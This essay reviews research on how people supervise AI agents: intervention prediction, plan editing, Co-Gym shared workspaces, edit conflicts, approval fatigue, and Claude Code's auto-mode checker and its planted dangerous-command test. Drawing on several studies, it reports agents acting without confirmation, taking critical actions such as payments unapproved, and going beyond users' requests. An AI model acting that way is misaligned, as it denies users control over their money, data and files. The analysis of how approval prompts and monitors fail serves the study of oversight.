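People stepped in to correct mistakes, get the agent out of loops, and handle page elements it couldn't, such as drop-down menus and captchas. They also stepped in when the agent's choices didn't suit them. Some participants asked the agent to buy toothpaste and thought of naming a brand only when they saw what it was choosing. This supports Zhai and colleagues' assumption that people work out what they want by watching the agent.

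Huq and colleagues described each user by four measures:

- Frequency is the number of interventions divided by the total number of steps.
- Intensity is the number of human steps divided by the number of agent steps.
- Position is how far through the task the human steps come, on average.
- Handback rate is the share of interventions after which the agent acts again.

Suppose a task has ten steps and the user takes over for steps four and five, then lets the agent finish. The frequency is 1/10, the intensity is 2/8, the average position is 0.45 and the handback rate is 1.

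A standard clustering method then sorted the 20 users into four groups. "Hands-off" users almost never stepped in. "Takeover" users stepped in rarely and late, and tended to finish the task themselves. "Hands-on" users stepped in often, also fairly late, and sometimes handed control back. "Collaborative" users stepped in briefly, earlier in the task, and consistently let the agent continue.

These descriptions are plausible, and they show that one fixed rule is unlikely to suit everyone. A countdown, for example, doesn't help someone who never intervenes. But the grouping method, k-means, always produces as many groups as the researcher requests, and the groups here averaged five people each, so a larger sample might divide differently.

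### Can a model predict when the user will step in?

If a model could predict when the user would intervene, the agent could ask for help at those moments and the user could stop watching the rest of the time. Huq and colleagues trained models to make this prediction. At each step, the model received the history, a screenshot, a text description of the page and the agent's proposed action, and chose whether to ask the user or continue. The researchers left out the hands-off users, who had no interventions to predict.

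The paper reports that training improved accuracy by 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points over the same models before training, which performed very poorly. Untrained Gemma 27B, for example, was right on 23.9% of steps because it would have asked the user almost every time. Training raised this to 85.3%. But users stepped in at only 37 of the 251 test steps, so a program that never asks would also be right 85.3% of the time.

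The share of interventions that a model catches is more useful, and by that measure no model here was close to replacing the user's own attention. The reported rates imply that the trained Gemma caught 8 of the 37 interventions (21.6%) and raised 8 false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Pro, without special training, caught 16 but raised 59 false alarms. The researchers also scored timing from 0 to 1, rewarding a request at the exact step where the user intervened and penalising earlier false alarms. The trained Gemma scored 0.303 and Claude 4 Sonnet 0.293.

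Another problem is that the training data, CowCorpus, records no intervention when a user overlooks a mistake, so the model learns that this was a good time to continue. Even a model that predicted interventions perfectly would repeat these lapses. In a preliminary study of 12 people's everyday AI use, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that users were often unaware of their lapses in oversight.

Huq and colleagues nevertheless built the predictor into a new version of the extension, PlowPilot, which prompts the user only when an intervention seems likely. They invited back the original 20 participants, of whom four came, and then recruited 12 new people. The 16 participants' ratings on six questions, covering matters such as control, effort and speed, averaged 36.8% higher than the earlier ratings of CowPilot. The rating for whether the agent had saved time rose from a neutral 4.05 out of 7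 to 5.25.

People seem to have liked being interrupted less. The comparison is weak, though, because most of the 16 had never used CowPilot, and the researchers didn't assign people to the two versions at random. Ratings also don't show whether the agent made fewer mistakes, since an agent that asks less often is more pleasant to use even if it sometimes fails to ask when it should. PlowPilot used versions of a smaller model, LLaVA 8B, whose general version had also caught only 8 of the 37 interventions in the earlier test.

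### Editing the plan between steps

A user can supervise the plan instead of watching individual clicks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that software developers already do this. They set limits in advance and plan with their agents, and they also monitor them and review the results.

*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea in a document editor for scientific researchers. The user highlights a question in their notes, and the agent proposes several plans, each a short list of steps such as "search for papers on this topic" and "summarise the common themes". The user chooses a plan and can then rewrite, add or delete steps and assign each step to themselves or the agent. If an edit makes the later steps incoherent, Cocoa replaces them.

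The user also chooses whether the agent continues without a response. In continuous mode, the agent goes from one step to the next until it reaches a step assigned to the user or the end of the plan. In stepwise mode, it stops after each step so the user can inspect the result, remove irrelevant papers or change the rest of the plan before it continues. Our dinner host could use this pause to replace "book the Italian restaurant" with "find a barbecue pitch", without having to interrupt the agent while it is acting.

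Stopping the agent early can save work. If a user finds a mistake in step two of a five-step plan after the agent has finished, Cocoa may have to run four steps again. Repeating literature searches is only a nuisance, because they change nothing outside the document. But if step two had emailed the team, the user couldn't unsend the email by editing the plan.

Feng and colleagues compared Cocoa with an ordinary chat assistant that used the same model, GPT-4o, and the same literature search tools. Sixteen researchers in computer science and related fields used each system for about 25 minutes to work on an open question from one of their own projects. On a five-point scale, the median rating for how easily they could steer the system was 4 for Cocoa and 3 for the chat assistant, and nobody rated Cocoa lower. Ratings didn't differ significantly for ease of use, with medians of 4 for Cocoa and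 4.5 for chat, or for general usefulness, with a median of 3.5 for both.

Participants also spent less of the session reading the agent's output with Cocoa than with chat (34% versus 54%) and more of it correcting or refining that output (15% versus 3%). They edited 28 of the 86 steps and reassigned 15. They used the extra control, but there is no sign that it improved their research results, at least in 25 minutes.

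Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the chat assistant was only one possible comparison. It lacked Cocoa's editable plan, pauses and editable results, so the study can't show which of these made Cocoa easier to steer. A version with an editable plan but no stepwise mode would have helped separate their effects.

In the lab, participants could assign steps to themselves, but most gave every step to the agent, some out of curiosity and at least one for lack of time. Seven of them later used Cocoa for a week on their own projects and kept more of the work for themselves, particularly writing, close reading and deciding on the main idea. They had volunteered to continue, so they may have liked Cocoa more than the others did. Still, the change suggests that short lab sessions can lead researchers to underestimate how much of the work people want to do themselves.

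Letting people edit an agent's plan doesn't always improve the plan. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study of 248 people on six simulated everyday tasks, including booking flights and making credit card payments. Participants' involvement helped repair imperfect plans and fix errors during execution, but in some tasks it made the plan worse. It also increased their mental effort and reduced their confidence in their decisions. Being involved didn't teach participants when to trust the agent, and the paper suggests that plausible but wrong plans misled them.

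## What changes when the person and the agent can both act at any time?

A CowPilot user has to pause the agent before taking over, and Cocoa's stepwise mode stops the agent so the user can edit the plan. Taking turns keeps the user and the agent from interfering with each other. If both can act at any time, each needs another way to learn what the other has done. *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) describes Co-Gym, an open framework that uses notifications instead of turns.

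### A person, an agent and a shared workspace

A Co-Gym session involves a person, an agent and an environment. The environment is a separate program that holds the workspace and carries out the actions of both. Researchers usually write a test environment as a function that takes an action and returns the result, which is enough when only the agent acts. Co-Gym's function also needs to know who is acting:

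```
obs, reward, done, private = env.step(role, action)
```

The `role` is either the user or the agent. The function returns what that party can now see, a score, whether the task is over, and whether the change was private.

The workspace has private parts, which only the person or only the agent can see, and public parts, which both can see. In Co-Gym's travel-planning task, search results are private and the travel plan is public. In its data-analysis task, the data, code and report are all public.

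Besides the tools for the task, each party has two coordination acts, sending a message and waiting. Either party can send several messages in a row, and the agent can write first. A party that waits signals to the environment that it is still there but has nothing to do for now.

A person can watch the screen change, but a language model receives new information only when a program sends it. Co-Gym sends notifications after four kinds of event:

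- A change to a public part of the workspace notifies everyone.
- A change to a private part notifies only its owner.
- A message notifies its recipients.
- A long enough period without activity notifies everyone.

Suppose our dinner host and the agent share a document containing the plan. An exchange might go like this:

1. The agent searches for Italian restaurants. The results are private, so Co-Gym notifies only the agent.
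2. The agent adds a restaurant and its £120 deposit to the plan. Co-Gym notifies both parties.
3. While the agent compares menus, the user sends two messages in a row, "The forecast looks good" and "Let's have a barbecue instead". Co-Gym notifies the agent of each.
4. Without waiting for a reply, the user deletes the restaurant from the plan. Co-Gym notifies both parties again.
5. The agent notes the change of plan and searches for barbecue pitches.
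6. The agent asks whether a park across town is too far, and waits. The user is on the phone to the park office. After a few quiet minutes Co-Gym notifies both parties, and the agent uses the time to collect dietary requirements.

The best agent that Shao and colleagues tested makes up to three language model calls for each notification. The first updates a scratchpad of notes that the agent keeps during the session. In the second, the agent chooses whether to act on the task, send a message or wait. If it chooses to act or send a message, it uses the third call to compose the action or message.

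The user can send a message at any time, but the agent reads it only when it next processes a notification. By then, the agent may already have taken an action such as paying a deposit.

### Better work, but less of it finished

Shao and colleagues first tested their agents with a user simulated by GPT-4o. The tasks were to plan 102 trips, write 100 related-work sections for research papers, and answer 110 questions from tables of data. The simulated user had information the agent lacked, such as a budget limit. It could answer questions, give feedback, act in the workspace, do nothing or end the session. The agents ran on four models from 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. Each model also did the tasks alone.

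Testing four models on three tasks gives twelve comparisons between agents working alone and agents collaborating. The best collaborating agent finished fewer tasks in nine of the twelve, but its finished work scored higher in eleven, significantly so in eight. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, the agent finished 94% of travel plans when collaborating, down from 99% alone, but the average score rose from 0.577 to 0.682 out of 1.

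The scores make the collaborating agents look better than they are because they leave out undelivered tasks. If an undelivered task counts as zero, the overall score is the delivery rate multiplied by the average score. For GPT-4o on travel planning, that gives 0.873 × 0.591 = 0.52 for the agent alone and 0.735 × 0.667 = 0.49 for the collaborating agent. By this measure, the collaborating agents score higher in only five of the twelve comparisons, and in none of the four on data analysis.

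Shao and colleagues say that the pairs sometimes failed to finish within the limit of 30 agent actions because of poor communication or coordination. But none of the travel sessions with GPT-4o's best collaborating agent reached that limit, and more than a quarter of them still ended without a delivered plan. The limit can't explain those failures. A plan counted as delivered if the shared editor wasn't empty at the end, so in those sessions it must have been empty. Shao and colleagues also read through 150 simulated sessions. In 46% of them, the agent had acted without confirming or announcing what it was doing, and in 33% it had repeated or left out actions.

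The ability to send messages was not enough to make an agent collaborate well. A simpler version of the agent had the same coordination acts but no separate call for choosing whether to act, send a message or wait. On data analysis with GPT-4o, it averaged 0.311, compared with 0.408 for the agent working alone and 0.434 for the version with the separate call.

### Ninety-nine real participants

The same framework also runs as a web application with a chat panel beside the shared workspace. Shao and colleagues recruited 99 people who had relevant expertise or a real need for the work, such as a trip to plan. The participants took part in 150 sessions with the best GPT-4o agent, 50 for each task. Afterwards, each participant compared the result with what the same kind of agent had produced alone from the original request.

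| Task | Preferred the joint result | 95% interval | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | User's actions taken directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 86% | 76–96% | 3.78 | 24% |
| Data analysis | 74% | 62–86% | 4.06 | 21% |
| Related work | 66% | 53–79% | 3.06 | 32% |

Every session delivered a result because participants made sure it did. The simulated user had been much less persistent, which is a reason to trust these sessions more than the simulation on whether a result gets delivered.

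People clearly preferred the joint result in all three tasks, which is unsurprising. The agent working alone had only the opening request, while participants in the joint session could add details they had forgotten, correct mistakes, and do some of the work. They also knew which result they had helped to make. The comparison doesn't count the participant's time or include a version in which the person worked without an agent. It supports letting people contribute during the run, which an ordinary chat assistant also allows, but doesn't show that they need to be able to act at any time.

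The last column is better evidence on that point. Between 21% and 32% of what users did was direct action in the environment, and the rest was messages and waiting. Users acted directly most when writing related-work sections, where they often had firm opinions about how to organise the papers. However, some direct actions were look-ups rather than edits. In one travel session that Shao and colleagues reproduce, the user ran several web searches and distance look-ups, which they could have done in another browser tab.

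Shao and colleagues also measured how evenly the two sides shared the lead. A language model labelled each message according to whether it took the initiative, for example by proposing what to do next or asking a concrete question. If the agent sent a share p of the messages that took the initiative, the balance is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

or 0 if one side took no initiative at all. In the travel session just mentioned, the agent took the initiative five times and the user six, so H is 0.99. A split of one to three gives 0.81. The averages for real users were 0.88 for travel, 0.74 for data analysis and 0.63 for related work. H has the same value whichever side is leading, but Shao and colleagues explain the low figure for related work by saying that users often had to instruct the agent step by step. That was also the task with the lowest satisfaction. The labels are fairly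 rough, since the model that assigned them agreed only moderately with human annotators.

### What went wrong between them

Shao and colleagues found communication failures in 65% of the real sessions. The most common was failing to report progress or say when a task was finished (33%), followed by acting without confirming or announcing the action (29%). In 40% of sessions the agent lost track of the situation, for instance by asking for something the user had already supplied. In 18% it took a critical action without the user's confirmation. In 11% it mishandled several messages at once, a problem that only arises if the user doesn't have to wait for a reply.

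The 65% figure covers failures of very different importance. One is not giving an estimated completion time, which few people would expect from a colleague looking up hotels. Better software around the agent could fix some others. Shao and colleagues point out that an interface showing each action as it happened would keep users informed even if the agent never reported anything. Taking a critical action without asking is more serious, and an interrupt inside the relevant tool would prevent it. A free-form workspace can also have such interrupts for payments and emails.

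All of these results come from models released in 2024, and newer ones may well communicate better. But users need progress reports whichever model the agent runs on. In a turn-based design, silence means the agent is still working, and a reply means it has finished. Without turns, the user can't tell from silence whether the agent is working, waiting or stuck.

### Does acting freely beat taking turns?

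To test the value of letting the user and agent act at any time, Shao and colleagues built a turn-taking version of Co-Gym. They removed the notifications and made the user and agent alternate, with the option of skipping a turn. An overlay stopped the user from doing anything during the agent's turn. Both versions used the same GPT-4o agent. Twenty professional travel planners used both versions to plan travel, and twenty data analysts used both to analyze data.

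The travel planners rated their satisfaction at an average of 3.95 out of 5 with free interaction and 3.55 when taking turns, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.012). The data analysts' averages were 4.25 and 3.55. In each group, 70% preferred free interaction. Participants said it felt more natural and let them step in at any time.

Their ratings of the finished work hardly differed. On a scale from 0 to 1, free interaction scored 0.84 against 0.81 in travel planning and 0.81 against 0.79 in data analysis. The larger gap is less than a sixth of a point on the original five-point scale.

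The 70% figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it means 14 of 20 people preferred free interaction. If people had no preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 12% of the time (p ≈ 0.12). Combining the two groups gives 28 of 40, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time, so the participants as a whole probably preferred their session with free interaction.

It is much less certain that free interaction caused the difference in satisfaction, because every participant used the turn-taking version first and the free version second, on a matched task. By the second session they had learned how the agent behaved, what it was bad at and how to phrase a request. That practice could account for some or all of the difference. The usual precaution is to give half the participants the free version first, so that practice helps both versions equally.

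The turn-taking version was also unusually strict, because it locked people out of the document while the agent worked. A CowPilot user can stop the agent halfway through a task, and a Cocoa user can ask it to pause after each step. The lockout was bound to annoy some people, so a milder form of turn-taking might have scored higher.

Shao and colleagues recommend free interaction where both sides can change a workspace and the user wants to shape the result directly. They don't claim it suits every task. The experiment is consistent with that advice. It provides some evidence that people enjoy the freedom, but almost none that it improves the work.

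### Overwritten edits

Letting the person and the agent work at the same time also creates problems that taking turns prevents. In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten professional designers to build web pages with an agent in Figma, a design program with a shared canvas. The designers could watch the agent place each element and often wanted to join in. But the agent recorded only that the canvas had changed, not who had changed it, and it sometimes undid or misread the designers' edits. Designers who experienced this stopped intervening while the agent was working.

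The simplest way to lose an edit is for one party to save over it, which can happen even if neither misreads anything. Suppose the agent reads the dinner plan, which says "table for twelve", and starts to rewrite it. Meanwhile, the user changes twelve to eleven. The agent then saves its version, which still says twelve, and erases the user's correction. Shao and colleagues' pseudocode for Co-Gym applies each action as it arrives, without checking which version of the workspace the actor had seen.

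Several coding agents make this check before they save. The agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) records when it read each file. If the file has changed since then, it rejects its own edit and has to read the file again. *Orchestral AI* (2026) does the same with a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes when they do. Database designers call this optimistic concurrency control. Everyone works without locks, on the assumption that clashes are rare, and the program checks for a clash only when saving.

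Checking the file that the agent is about to change isn't always enough, because the agent may have relied on other files too. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, present a system called STORM that refuses an edit if any file the agent has read has since changed. Suppose the guest list and the dinner plan are separate files:

```
agent reads guests.txt             version 3, twelve people
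agent reads plan.txt               version 5
user edits guests.txt              now version 4, eleven people
agent saves "table for twelve" in plan.txt

check plan.txt only                5 = 5, so the program accepts it
check every file the agent read    3 ≠ 4, so the program refuses it
```

When STORM rejects an edit, it sends the agent the file's current contents and a list of what has changed so the agent can try again. It also briefly reserves the file for that agent, to keep two agents from endlessly invalidating each other's work.

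In a test on 16 programming projects, four agents using STORM worked in one shared folder. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, their code passed 82.5% of tests on average, compared with 63.8% for four agents that worked in separate copies and merged them at the end, and 66.4% for a single agent. With the two other models, STORM again beat separate copies but did slightly worse than the single agent. Its advantage over separate copies suggests that finding conflicts early is better than resolving them at the end.

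All the parties in that experiment were agents, and the trade-offs would be different if one were a person. An agent can retry a refused edit in seconds, but few people would accept having to redo a paragraph. If a reservation shut the user out of the guest list while the agent retried, the user would again be waiting for a turn. The strict rule could also hold up the agent constantly, because a user who is typing changes the file every few seconds. Correcting a misspelt name in the guest list would block the agent's edit to the plan, just as removing a guest would.

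### Merging both edits

Shared document editors usually avoid refusing edits by merging everyone's changes. *CoWriter* (2026), a writing tool in which a person and an agent edit one document, does this with an existing protocol, Yjs. Yjs stores the document as a conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT), a structure whose copies become identical once they have received the same edits, in any order. If the user corrects the first paragraph while the agent extends the third, both changes survive and neither has to retry.

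A merged document can still contradict itself. If the user changes the heading to "Barbecue in the park" while the agent adds "The restaurant opens at seven" underneath, a CRDT keeps both edits. *AgentRoom* (2026), a shared workspace for several coding agents, merges edits character by character and then checks that the brackets in the code still balance. That catches some broken code, but there is no equivalent check for a dinner plan. AgentRoom also lets an agent claim a file, and rejects other agents' claims until the first agent releases it. Claims prevent contradictions within a file by bringing back turn-taking for that file.

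### Decisions from an outdated copy

An agent can make mistakes in a changing workspace even if it edits nothing. If a file changes after the agent reads it, the old contents stay in the agent's context, the text the model reads at each step, and look as current as everything else there. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) defines an observation as stale when it is still in the agent's context but no longer matches what the agent would get by reading the source again.

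In one example, an agent maintains an online shop and reads that orders of 100 or more qualify for free shipping. Somebody then lowers the threshold to 50. When a user asks whether an order of 60 ships free, the agent answers no.

The researchers measured how often this happens with 40 questions that each required an agent to find facts in a folder of documents. Before each run, they replaced a fact the agent needed with a false statement. They restored the fact as soon as the agent had read the false statement, so the agent could have found the truth by opening the file again. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 40.

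| Model | No help | Told that a file changed | Made to view the changes | Given the new contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 26 | 36 | 40 |
| GLM 5.2 | 15 | 23 | 31 | 40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 | 31 | 38 | 40 |

Without help, these 2026 models got 40% to 63% of the questions wrong. All three got every question right when nobody changed the files, so the questions themselves weren't too hard. Alerting the agent that a file had changed helped surprisingly little. Making it view the changes helped more but took more steps. The last column shows the researchers' own system, Concord, which tracks where each piece of text in the agent's context came from. Concord updates the text in place if the source changes slightly, but if it changes a lot, Concord removes the old text and prompts the agent to read the file again. Across the three models, Concord used 46% fewer tokens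 (the units of text that models process) than making the agent view the changes.

The test exaggerates how often staleness matters, since every edit changed a fact the agent needed, immediately after the agent had read it. In an ordinary shared folder, most edits would be irrelevant, so Concord marks a passage as stale only if an edit overlaps it. A corrected name on page nine doesn't make what the agent read on page two stale. The tested version also detected only changes made with one editing tool. To detect a user's edits in another program, it would need to watch the file system.

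*CORVUS* (2026) describes a simpler remedy for coding agents, which is to fetch the latest contents of all relevant files before every reasoning step. Co-Gym similarly gives the agent the current state of the workspace with each notification. But its agent also keeps a scratchpad, where a note such as "twelve guests, Italian" stays until the agent changes it.

### Keeping track of versions in office files

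Programmers have long had tools that record every version of a file and show what changed, but these work best on plain text. A dinner budget may be a spreadsheet and the venue's contract a PDF. An agent typically edits the original files but searches a parsed copy, which is text extracted by a program. It must keep the two in sync even before the user edits anything. Otherwise, it might change a price in the spreadsheet, search for it a minute later and find the old one.

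Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *StagedWorkspace*, propose a workspace that ties everything to the version it came from. It gives the agent three views:

- W, the original files as they are now
- C, the parsed copies, each labelled with the hash of the file that it came from
- Δ, the differences between the files at the start and the files now

After each batch of edits, the system recomputes the hashes. If a parsed copy's hash no longer matches its file, the system marks the copy as stale until it re-extracts the text.

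StagedWorkspace also keeps a journal of proposed edits. Each entry records who made the edit, which file it changes and the hash of the version the editor started from. Suppose the agent and the user both edit the same version of a budget, and the workspace accepts the user's change first. The agent's edit then has an outdated starting hash, so the system holds it for the agent or a reviewer to reconcile. Edits that don't conflict go ahead, and the system can reverse accepted edits. The record of who made each edit would also have helped the Figma agent that couldn't tell the designers' edits from its own.

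Hua and colleagues ran two sets of ablations, experiments that remove part of a system to see what it contributes. In one set, they removed either the parsed copies or the original files. Without the parsed copies, accuracy fell by 8 to 12 percentage points on a benchmark about a large archive of financial PDFs. On APEX-Agents, a benchmark of professional work that often requires agents to produce or change files, removing the originals lowered scores by 5 to 9 points, while removing the parsed copies made no statistically significant difference.

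The other ablation used 57 file-editing tasks from APEX-Agents. The system recorded all changes in both conditions, but the agent could inspect them before submitting its work in only one. This ability raised the average score by 2.5 points for Gemini 3 Flash, 3.8 for GPT-5.4 Nano and 8.5 for GPT-5.4 Mini. Hua and colleagues give no margins of error for these gains, and with only 57 tasks, the smaller ones could easily be due to chance.

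These experiments show that agents benefit from having both kinds of file, and perhaps from reviewing their own edits. They don't test the protection against conflicts, because version tracking stayed on in every condition and no person took part, so nobody edited a file while the agent was using it. The journal is a sensible design for a workspace shared with a person, but Hua and colleagues haven't yet shown how often it would detect a conflict or how much extra work it would create for the user.

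### Working out what an edit means

A version check can show that the user removed a restaurant from the plan, but the agent still has to work out why. The restaurant may have been too expensive, the user may want no restaurants at all, or the user may have moved it to another document.

Son and colleagues built a second Figma agent, Cleo, to deal with this. Cleo separates the designer's actions from its own and summarises each. Between actions, it decides whether to change its plan in response to the designer's edit or leave the edit alone as independent work. If the designer's edit conflicts with Cleo's work, the designer's edit takes priority.

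Twelve professional designers used Cleo to make web pages. In 34% of their 255 requests, they worked on the design while Cleo was still working on it. Some corrected an element to show Cleo what they wanted, which they found easier than describing it. Others did parts Cleo hadn't reached yet, or copied a half-finished section and developed it separately. They gave spoken instructions during 27% of the requests and stopped Cleo early in 7%. In 30%, they turned to their own work straight away and never watched.

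This study was exploratory. The designers didn't use the earlier agent for comparison, and Son and colleagues didn't measure whether Cleo interpreted edits correctly or whether the pages were any better. Cleo's ability to tell edits apart may explain why designers joined in, but the two studies also used different tasks and people.

The designers stepped in because the agent had done poor work in 15% of requests and because it had misunderstood the task in 11%. A more capable agent should make both less common. But they also stepped in because they wanted to see or use a result early (15%), were ready to refine the details (10%), or had a new idea while watching (4%). A better agent wouldn't remove those reasons, unless it finished too quickly for them to watch it work.

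## How well do people check what agents ask them to approve?

An approval prompt protects the user only if they read it and can tell a good request from a bad one. Our dinner host would probably read "Pay the £120 deposit?", because it is their money and they see few such questions. A developer using a coding agent may see dozens or hundreds of requests a day, mostly for harmless commands. Approval fatigue is the tendency to check each request less carefully after answering many others. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Perplexity and Anthropic, which both sell agents, each named it a core vulnerability of human oversight.

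### Approved commands and rejected plans

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had earlier put the figure at 93%. However, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents.

The approval rate doesn't show how carefully people check requests. If only one request in a hundred should be refused, a perfect reviewer will approve 99%, and Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. To measure carelessness, we would need to know how many of the approved requests should have been refused.

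The contrast with plans suggests that people pay more attention to plans, but there are other explanations. Rejecting a plan is often a way of editing it. In Claude Code, the user chooses "No, keep planning" and then tells the agent what to change. People also have more opinions about plans. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a language model to classify the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Our dinner host cares whether the team eats Italian food or has a barbecue, but not which search terms the agent uses.

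Users' settings are better evidence that the prompts annoy them. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that a computer runs directly. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking. But we can't tell from this how risky automatic approval is, because people don't report sessions in which nothing went wrong.

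### One dangerous command

Anthropic tested people's attention directly. Through a research company, it paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. The testers knew the study was an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the prompt did not run that command, because only the displayed text had changed.

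Anthropic gave the same commands to the automated checker in Claude Code's auto mode, a second language model that approves or blocks actions in the user's place. The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and the checker stopped 89%. Anthropic also reports that the checker stopped 800 commands that the testers let through, and the testers stopped 6 that the checker let through. The rest of the table can be calculated from these figures.

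| | Checker stopped it | Checker allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the human tester or the checker could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. The checker alone catches 89.0%, so adding the tester raises the catch rate by only 0.6 percentage points.

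A second reviewer is most useful if they notice what the first one misses. The testers stopped about 15% of the commands that the checker also stopped, but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands the checker missed seem to have been harder for people too. However, the calculation assumes that a person sees every prompt. Someone who saw only the few actions the checker was unsure about might read them more carefully, but the experiment didn't test this.

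The 13.6% figure may not apply to ordinary users. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had no files or customers to lose. Some may have reasoned that a dangerous command couldn't do much harm in a test environment. But they also knew it was an evaluation, which may have made them more careful than usual. Each tester saw only one swapped prompt, so it's unclear whether someone who let one dangerous command through would let another through.

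Anthropic also sells Claude Code and wants users to let it run for longer. The comparison doesn't report how often the checker blocked harmless actions, so a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%. This checker doesn't do that. In an earlier test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, it blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones.

These objections make the exact figure unreliable, but the gap is very large. Even if real users stopped such commands four times as often as the testers did, they would stop only about 54% of them.

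### How much of this is fatigue?

The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. The drop could be due to fatigue, or the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

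Even early in the session, the testers stopped only 17% of the dangerous commands. If they had kept up that rate, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143, so fatigue within the session explains only about 36 of the 910 dangerous approvals. The testers may have brought careless habits from earlier work, or they may not have understood the commands.

In 31 of the incident reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the approval prompt showed a command but not what the command would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a script called "setup" looks routine, but the script could contain anything. Reading the prompt carefully doesn't help much unless the user also opens the script.

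Developers admit that they check permission prompts unevenly. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the permission questions, 47.7% said they read prompts carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that the agent wasn't saving time if "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

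Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action, such as running a destructive command or reading passwords, without looking closely. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were almost as likely to do this (61%) as other developers (67%). Knowing the risks didn't seem to help either, as 70% of developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents did this, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The respondents were volunteers reporting on their own behavior, though they had little reason to exaggerate their carelessness.

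### Fewer prompts and plainer language

If people tire of prompts, asking less often may catch more mistakes. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) finds this effect in a model of a reviewer who tires, though it didn't test real people. Anthropic's figures can illustrate the idea. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, of which four are dangerous, two in each half. Suppose also that the user stops 17% of the dangerous actions in the first fifty prompts and 5% after that. A user who sees all 100 will stop, on average,

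2 × 0.17 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.44 dangerous actions.

If a filter instead shows the user only twenty actions, including three of the four dangerous ones, the user will stop 3 × 0.17 = 0.51 dangerous actions on average. The filter helps slightly, even though it misses one dangerous action. But about three and a half of the four still go ahead with or without the filter, so showing fewer prompts isn't enough if people can't judge the ones they see.

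*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested fewer prompts with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. All participants saw the same plain-language descriptions.

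One group had to approve every action. For the second group, a language model approved eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went too far. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| How the assistant got permission | Average prompts | Share of the seven actions blocked |
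|---|---|---|
| User approved each action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Model reviewed each action first | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| User wrote rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

Having fewer prompts didn't make people stricter. Those who wrote rules set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They approved 67% of the excessive actions they saw. Yan doesn't establish why this group was so lenient. The groups weren't perfectly comparable, because Yan recruited extra people for only the third group after the original random assignment. The sessions were also too short to test what happens after fifty prompts.

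People asked to approve each action blocked about 60% of the excessive ones, far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. The plain descriptions may have helped, and more than a third of the actions were excessive, so participants had more reason to stay alert. However, approving an excessive action wasn't always a mistake. Of the 34 people asked to approve each action, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome even if they hadn't asked for it. Only seven let it publicly announce that they were travelling.

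A company could measure how well its reviewers check agents' work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output and recording whether the reviewer notices them, much as Anthropic did with its testers. It also suggests rotating people between tasks and giving the review to someone who doesn't benefit from approving the work.

### How auto mode decides

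Auto mode removes most approval prompts from Claude Code. According to Anthropic, it handles the agent's actions as follows:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead. So do actions that the user has already allowed with a narrow rule.
2. Edits to files in the project folder also go ahead, since the user can review them later.
3. The checker reviews the remaining actions, including shell commands and web requests. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, it reviews it again, this time reasoning before it decides.
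4. If the checker blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, or asks the user.
5. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user for approval.

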